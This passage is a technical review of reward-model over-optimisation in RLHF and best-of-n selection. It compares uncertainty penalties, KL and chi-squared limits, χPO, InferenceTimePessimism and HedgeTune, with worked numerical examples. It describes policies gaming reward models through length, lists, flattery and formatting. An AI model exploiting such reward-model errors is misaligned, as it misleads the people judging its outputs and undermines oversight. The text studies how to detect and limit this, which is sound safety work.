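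The reward model's hidden states were still useful. With the penalty alone, final accuracy on GSM8K was 79.8 percent when the predictor learned to match them and 72.9 percent when it learned to match a randomly initialised network.

Formatting may account for part of the gain. The GSM8K prompt included an instruction to end with the answer in a set format. In one example, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was long and had a wrong answer in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. Yu and colleagues say that the penalty filters out wrongly formatted responses, which can be marked wrong even if they contain the right answer, but they do not measure how much of the improvement this explains. Many tasks in BIG-Bench Hard are multiple-choice, so the reward model's final accuracy of 1.7 percent is worse than guessing. This suggests that many of the responses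 it chose did not contain an answer that the checker could read. If so, a simple format check might have produced some of the same improvement.

The results may also depend on the reward model, because a penalty has less to correct when the score does not deteriorate. Yu and colleagues mainly used a small reward model that showed clear over-optimisation on GSM8K. Gui and colleagues' tests on mathematics questions showed no clear decline when the reward models saw both question and answer.

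A theorem in the paper gives conditions under which caution should work. The theorem assumes that the true reward and the reward model's score are both linear in a response's features, but that the score also gives weight to some irrelevant features. The predictor is trained only on responses without the irrelevant features, so its error grows as those features get stronger. With a suitable penalty, the chosen response's true reward falls short of the best among the n responses by an amount that stays bounded as n grows. Plain best-of-n achieves a fixed fraction of the best possible true reward, 71 percent if the irrelevant features contribute as much variance to the score as the relevant ones.

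The experiments did not meet the condition on the training data, because the predictor learned from the language model's own responses. Any flaws common in those responses would look typical, so the penalty would not discourage them.

A predictor that matches the reward model's features more closely can be worse at detecting unusual responses. Versions with a more elaborate architecture had a prediction loss of 0.127, compared with at least 0.242 for the simpler versions, but their final accuracy was lower, at 78.4 to 80.2 percent compared with 81.3 to 82.2 percent. Yu and colleagues explain that the elaborate versions also predicted the features of unusual responses well, so they could not distinguish these responses from typical ones.

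### What each method can detect

An ensemble detects disagreement among its models, so it works best on errors that depend on the random seed. Suppose one model overrates answers that open with a quotation. The others probably score those answers normally, so the variance penalty lowers the ensemble's score for them. Caution and the last-layer method may miss this error, because such an answer can otherwise be ordinary.

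Those two methods can detect unfamiliar responses even when several reward models agree on them. A string of rare tokens might score highly with every member of an ensemble, but its features would probably be hard to predict and unlike those in the preference data. However, a correct but original solution may also look unfamiliar, in which case the penalty would favour a routine wrong answer.

None of these methods can reliably detect a mistake that is common in the training data and shared by all the models, such as overrating flattery because the labellers did. If frank answers are rare in the data, the penalty may even make the problem worse by deducting more from them than from flattering ones.

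Penalties on individual responses are also limited because they do not measure how often the policy produces each kind of response. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, one response in twelve in the data was already a list, so another list would be familiar, but half of the policy's responses became lists. AdvPO's deduction depends on the policy's average hidden state, so it could grow as lists became more common, but the many lists already in the data would tend to keep it small.

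A developer who notices a shared error can correct it directly, for example by adjusting scores for length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias at a time shifts optimisation pressure to other biases. A policy that can no longer gain reward from longer answers may start to use more lists or flattery if the reward model overrates those too.

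## Keeping the policy close to the data

Developers can restrict how far the policy moves from the reference policy instead of changing the reward estimate with an uncertainty penalty. Reward models usually learn from responses like the reference policy's, so they should be most accurate for policies close to it.

### Early stopping and the KL coefficient

The simplest restriction is to stop optimising early. The best place to stop is where true reward peaks, but the reward estimate keeps rising past that point, so a developer has to measure true reward at several strengths of optimisation to find the peak.

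In the earlier best-of-n example based on Gao and colleagues' formula, gold reward peaked at 1.00 when n was 147 and had fallen to 0.95 by n = 1,000. If the rewards of individual responses have a standard deviation of 1, separating these two values by two standard errors takes about 3,200 graded responses at each n. Because the peak is flat, a small error in choosing n also loses little gold reward.

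The right coefficient, β, for a KL penalty depends on the scale and accuracy of the reward model. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a coefficient tuned for one reward model may not suit another. With noisy labels, Coste and colleagues' single reward model needed a much larger coefficient than their ensembles did. If true reward and error are independent and normal, stronger optimisation never lowers true reward, and any limit on the policy only reduces the gain.

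### Why chi-squared divergence controls the error

Write w(y) for π(y)/π_ref(y), the factor by which optimisation has multiplied a response's probability. KL divergence averages log w over the new policy's responses, while *chi-squared divergence* averages (w − 1)² over the reference policy's, although some papers halve it. Because w averages 1 under the reference policy,

1 + χ² = E_ref[w²] = E_π[w].

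This is the average factor by which the new policy's responses have become more likely. In the earlier example where every response became twenty times as likely, this factor is 20, so the chi-squared divergence is 19.

The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. Applied to w and the error, it gives

average error under π = E_ref[w × error] ≤ √(1 + χ²) × √E_ref[error²].

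The root mean squared error on the reference policy's responses and the χ² divergence together bound the average error after optimisation. KL divergence gives no such bound without further assumptions about the error.

Suppose the reference policy gives one response with probability one in a million, and the reward model overestimates that response by 1,000 points but scores all others correctly. The root mean squared error under the reference policy is then 1. Now suppose a new policy gives this response 1 percent of the time. The table compares this case with one in which the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the new policy shifts them all up slightly.

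| Change in the policy | KL divergence | χ² | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal errors shift up by 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Rare response rises to 1 percent | 0.08 | 100 | 10 |

Both rows have the same KL divergence and original root mean squared error, but the average error is about 25 times as large in the second. Limiting χ² to 0.18 would keep the rare response below 0.05 percent and the average error at about 0.42. A KL penalty can fail in the same way when the reward estimate has a heavy tail, because the policy can move a little probability to very rare outcomes.

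The chi-squared limit is infinite if the error's tail is so heavy that its mean square is infinite. The mean squared error is also hard to measure, because a sample of a few thousand responses would almost certainly miss the one-in-a-million response and give an estimate of zero.

For well-behaved errors, the limit is much too loose. Under best-of-n, 1 + χ² is n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2. With n = 1,000, the inequality allows an average error of 22 standard deviations, but the average would be 3.24 standard deviations if the score consisted only of normally distributed error.

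### How a chi-squared penalty changes the policy

The policy that maximises average r̂ − (β/2) × χ² has a simple form. Increasing w(y) gains r̂(y) but costs β × (w(y) − 1) at the margin. At the optimum, the difference must be the same for every response that the policy still gives, so

w(y) = max{0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β},

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability therefore rises in a straight line with its score, instead of exponentially as it does under a KL penalty. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the chi-squared penalty never makes a response more than 11 times as likely. The KL penalty can make it up to 22,000 times as likely.

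Suppose two prompts each have one response that scores 1, and all their other responses score 0. Under the reference policy, the high-scoring response has a probability of 10 percent for the first prompt and 0.01 percent for the second. The table gives that response's probability for each prompt after optimisation.

| Penalty | Common response (10%) | Rare response (0.01%) |
|---|---|---|
| KL, β = 0.1 | 99.96% | 69% |
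| KL, β = 0.42 | 55% | 0.11% |
| Chi-squared, β = 0.1 | 100% | 0.11% |

A reward model is usually trained on many examples of common responses and few of rare ones. A KL penalty with a coefficient large enough to limit the probability of a rare response also prevents the policy from fully adopting a common one. The chi-squared penalty avoids this trade-off.

### Chi-squared preference optimisation

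Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, ask whether over-optimisation happens because the comparisons contain too little information or because algorithms use them badly. They argue that the algorithms are at least part of the cause, and propose a small change to direct preference optimisation (DPO).

DPO recovers a response's reward, β log w, from the optimal KL-penalised policy. A pure chi-squared penalty doesn't allow this, because the optimal policy gives some responses zero probability and their rewards cannot be recovered from it. Huang and colleagues therefore use both penalties together, which gives

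reward = β × (w + log w) + a constant for the prompt.

*Chi-squared preference optimisation*, or χPO, replaces log w in DPO's loss with w + log w and clips very large differences in reward.

Suppose β is 0.1 and the comparisons imply that one response is worth 2 points more than another. If the worse response keeps its original probability, DPO must multiply the better one's probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million, to match that difference. χPO must multiply it by only about 18. Both methods can instead widen the gap by making the worse response rarer, because the two formulas are almost the same when w is small.

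The method has a guarantee of the single-policy kind described in the section on pessimism. For a comparison policy with coverage C = 1 + χ², and M labelled comparisons, the shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to

V × e²ᴿ × √(C × log(K/δ) / M),

where R is the range of true reward, K is the number of policies the method chooses from and δ is the accepted probability of failure. V limits how much the rewards implied by any of those policies can differ between responses to the same prompt. The set must also include the optimal policy under the combined penalty. By contrast, DPO can need all-policy coverage.

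With R = 4, the factor e²ᴿ is about 3,000, so the formula is a better guide to how data requirements grow with C than to how many comparisons a developer should buy. Huang and colleagues say this factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model and appears in all earlier work of this kind.

The best β depends on C, which the developer doesn't know. Choosing β from the amount of data alone replaces √C with C in the guarantee. For a comparison policy with C = 10, the developer would then need ten times as many comparisons to get the same guarantee.

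### A supervised loss as pessimism

Many developers add a supervised fine-tuning loss to preference training, which rewards the policy for keeping a set of reference answers probable. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) interprets this as a form of pessimism. It starts from a contest between the policy π and an adversary that chooses the reward function r:

max over π, min over r, of η × [E_π(r) − E_base(r) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)] + L(r).

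E_base is the average over a baseline policy's responses, L(r) measures how badly r fits the labelled comparisons, and η sets the balance between them. The adversary chooses r to lower the policy's reward relative to the baseline's, but is penalised for departing from the labels. It can lower the reward of a response with little increase in L(r) when the comparisons provide little information about that response, so the policy gains little by favouring it.

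The supervised loss appears if the adversary moves first. For any r, the best policy π_r satisfies r = β log(π_r/π_ref) + β log Z, and its average reward minus the KL penalty is β log Z. Substituting both into the square brackets cancels β log Z and leaves

−β × E_base[log(π_r/π_ref)].

The adversary now minimises the DPO loss minus ηβ × E_base[log π_r]. The second term is an ordinary supervised loss on the baseline's responses, so a developer can train the policy directly without computing the adversarial reward.

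In the earlier example of a prompt with three responses, DPO's loss was the same whether the new policy gave the two labelled responses a probability of 50 percent each or 1 percent each. If the baseline gives each of those two half the time, the supervised loss is 0.69 in the first case and 4.61 in the second. Adding it to DPO's loss therefore favours the first policy, which gives only responses that labellers had seen.

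Letting the adversary move first can change the outcome of the contest. Huang and colleagues note that existing guarantees for this method assume the available policies form a convex set, roughly meaning that a mixture of two policies is also available. Language models with a fixed architecture do not satisfy this assumption. They prove that without convexity the method can fail to achieve a single-policy guarantee. This is a worst-case result, so the supervised loss may still help in practice.

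### Best-of-n with a limit on selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, applied the same ideas to selection at inference time, when the language model's weights are fixed. Let ε be the root mean squared error of the reward model on the reference policy's responses, and suppose true reward lies between 0 and 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-n falls short of a comparison policy with coverage C by at most

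C/n + ε√n.

The first term is the risk that the n samples contain nothing as good as the comparison policy's responses. The second is the performance lost by selecting on the reward model's errors. The table uses C = 4 and ε = 0.01.

| n | C/n | ε√n | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 86 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Best-of-n can actually incur the loss in the second term. Suppose the reward model is wrong about one response in n and right about the rest. A root mean squared error of ε then allows an error of ε√n on each response it gets wrong, and best-of-n draws at least one such response 63 percent of the time. Huang and colleagues construct problems in which best-of-n loses about this much.

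They also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall smaller than about √(C × ε²), which is 0.02 in this example. Even with the ideal n, the shortfall of best-of-n can be much larger than this, because n controls both how many good responses it finds and how strongly it selects. Best-of-n comes close to the limit if the comparison policy never makes any response much more likely than the reference policy does, which is a stricter condition than a low average ratio between the two probabilities.

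Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two roles by sampling from the chi-squared-penalised policy:

1. Draw n responses and score them.
2. Find the λ for which max{0, (r̂ − λ)/β} averages 1 over those responses.
3. Draw new responses one at a time, and accept each with a probability proportional to max{0, (r̂ − λ)/β}.
4. Return the first response accepted. If none of n is accepted, return one further draw.

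Suppose five responses score 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 1.0. With β = 0.1, λ is 0.55, so a response scoring 1.0 is nine times as likely to be accepted as one scoring 0.6, and responses with the three lower scores are never accepted. With β = 0.3, λ falls to 0.25. If new draws have the same five scores equally often, the rule then returns a response scoring 1.0 half the time and never returns one scoring 0.2.

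A larger n makes this sampling more accurate without making the selection any stronger. Once n is at least about 1/β, again leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

√(C × ε²) + β × C + ε²/β.

The best β is ε/√C. In the example, this is 0.005, which makes each term 0.02 and the total 0.06, and the limit is the same for every n above about 200. A similar rule with a KL penalty could need a number of samples that grows exponentially with 1/β.

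The guarantee is a lower bound on performance. Huang and colleagues note that true reward can still decline as n grows if the method starts out above this bound, but the reward cannot fall below it. The bound also depends on choosing β well. If β is ten times too large or too small, the limit in the example rises from 0.06 to 0.22, which is worse than the 0.14 for best-of-n with the ideal n. This comparison is rough because the constants are missing, but it shows that the method replaces the problem of choosing n with that of choosing β.

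In tests on GSM8K with one reward model and several language models, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then declined as n grew, while the new method's did not decline. The new method also reached a higher peak than best-of-n in several of the wider tests.

### Finding the right amount of selection

If a developer can obtain some true rewards, another approach is to estimate where the peak is. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* gives a method for this, called HedgeTune. It uses responses that have both a reward estimate and a true reward, perhaps from a more expensive reward model. It converts each estimate into a rank u between 0 and 1, then finds the n at which more selection stops helping:

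average of r(u) × (1 + n log u) × uⁿ⁻¹ = 0,

where r(u) is the true reward at rank u and the average is over all ranks. The left side is the rate at which best-of-n's average true reward changes with n.

In the paper's toy example, true reward is proportional to u¹² × (1 − u), so it is highest at a rank of about 92 percent and zero at the very top. Average true reward under best-of-n is then proportional to n/[(n + 12)(n + 13)]. Scaled so that the best response is worth 1, it takes these values:

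| n | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 156 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 |

The formula peaks at n = √156, or about 12.5, and n = 12 and n = 13 do equally well. By n = 156, selection has lost all its benefit.

The paper uses the slope of r(u) at the bottom and top ranks to predict whether true reward will rise and then fall. The slope at the top determines what happens at large n, and if it is downward, true reward eventually falls. But the slope at the bottom is a poor guide to what happens at first. In the toy example it is zero, which the paper classifies as immediate decline, although true reward more than triples by n = 12. The initial direction depends on the whole curve, and setting n = 1 in the equation above shows that true reward rises at first if r(u) has a positive covariance with log u.

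Khalaf and colleagues also state that true reward can have at most one peak or trough for any bounded r(u), which is too strong. Suppose the right answers are at ranks between 50 and 90 percent and in the top 0.01 percent. The chance of selecting a right answer is 40 percent with one response, 60 percent with three, 1 percent with a hundred and nearly 100 percent with 100,000, so it has both a peak and a trough. Gui and colleagues' result allows for this because it limits true reward to at most as many turning points as r(u) has. If the curve has several turning points, HedgeTune can find the wrong one.

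HedgeTune also needs many responses near the top of the ranking. With 10,000 graded responses and n = 1,000, about 63 percent of the weight falls on the top ten. Someone who has graded thousands of responses to one prompt could return the best one, so the method is mainly useful if the same n works for new prompts.

*Best-of-Poisson*, from the same paper, makes the strength of selection continuous. It draws one response plus a random number from a Poisson distribution with mean μ, and keeps the one with the highest score. The chance that every rank is below u is u × e^(−μ(1−u)), and differentiating this gives the density of the selected rank:

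(1 + μu) × e^(−μ(1−u)).

This is close to an exponential function of rank, which is the form of the optimal KL-penalised policy when the reward is the rank itself. At the same average rank, its KL divergence exceeds that of the optimal policy by at most 0.007 nats.

The practical gain over best-of-n is small. Best-of-n with n = 10 selects responses with an average rank of 0.909 at a KL divergence of 1.403 nats. Best-of-Poisson reaches the same rank at 1.398 nats but draws 10.9 responses on average. Yu and colleagues also see limited improvement over best-of-n, probably because best-of-n already acts like a KL-penalised policy. This near-equivalence applies to ranks, but developers usually train policies on raw scores, which can weight the top responses very differently.

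*Soft best-of-n* weakens selection without reducing the number of samples. It picks each of the n candidates with a probability proportional to exp(θ × score), so θ = 0 gives a random choice and a very large θ approximates ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested it on 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post, written by a 1.4-billion-parameter model. They used a reward estimate that was correct except among the best responses, whose order they reversed. When only the top 5 percent were reversed, soft best-of-n with the best θ improved the expected reward by 10 percent over best-of-n from about n = 50. They measured this reward as the chance of beating a random summary by at least 10 percent.

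They also trained 44-million-parameter reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model. Each reward model then ranked 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When gold reward rose and then fell, a suitable n or θ kept the policy at the peak. Some reward models disagreed with the gold model from the start, and for those it was best not to select at all.

### Good responses that a limit blocks

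Yu and colleagues call the chi-squared sampling rule "overly conservative in practice". They object that a limit on the policy's distribution penalises equally unusual responses equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them, so it can block a response that is both unusual and better. They add that the rule struggles to beat best-of-n with a well-chosen n for most combinations of language model and reward model. Adam Block co-wrote both papers.

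In the earlier table, the chi-squared penalty raised the rare response from 0.01 to 0.11 percent because of its score and rarity, so a brilliant solution would get the same increase as a scoring mistake. If the response really is worth 1 and all the others 0, the policy misses almost all the available reward.

The guarantee does not rule out this loss. A policy that always gives the rare response has a coverage coefficient of 10,000, so the unavoidable part of the limit, √(C × ε²), is 100ε. If the reward model is wrong only about this response, and by a full point, then ε is 0.01 and the limit is 1, the largest possible loss. Someone who knows only that ε is 0.01 cannot tell whether the response is excellent or worthless, and no selection rule can do well in both cases.

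A method can do better only by using more information about where the reward model errs. Yu and colleagues' "caution" method assumes that errors come with unfamiliar features, and its gains on GSM8K support this for one reward model. But its guarantee holds only in a simple linear model, while the chi-squared guarantee needs only a small mean squared error. Their main experiments compare caution with plain best-of-n rather than the chi-squared rule, so they don't measure how much reward that rule loses by being conservative.

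Collecting labels in rounds can relax the limit without such an assumption. Suppose that in each round a developer optimises the policy under the chi-squared penalty with β = 0.1, labels some of the new policy's responses, retrains the reward model and makes the new policy the reference. If the rare response keeps its score of 1, its probability rises from 0.01 percent to 0.11, 1.2, 13 and then 100 percent over four rounds. A sample of 1,000 responses would contain about one example after the first round and twelve after the second, so labellers would have a good chance of correcting a mistaken high score while the response was still uncommon.
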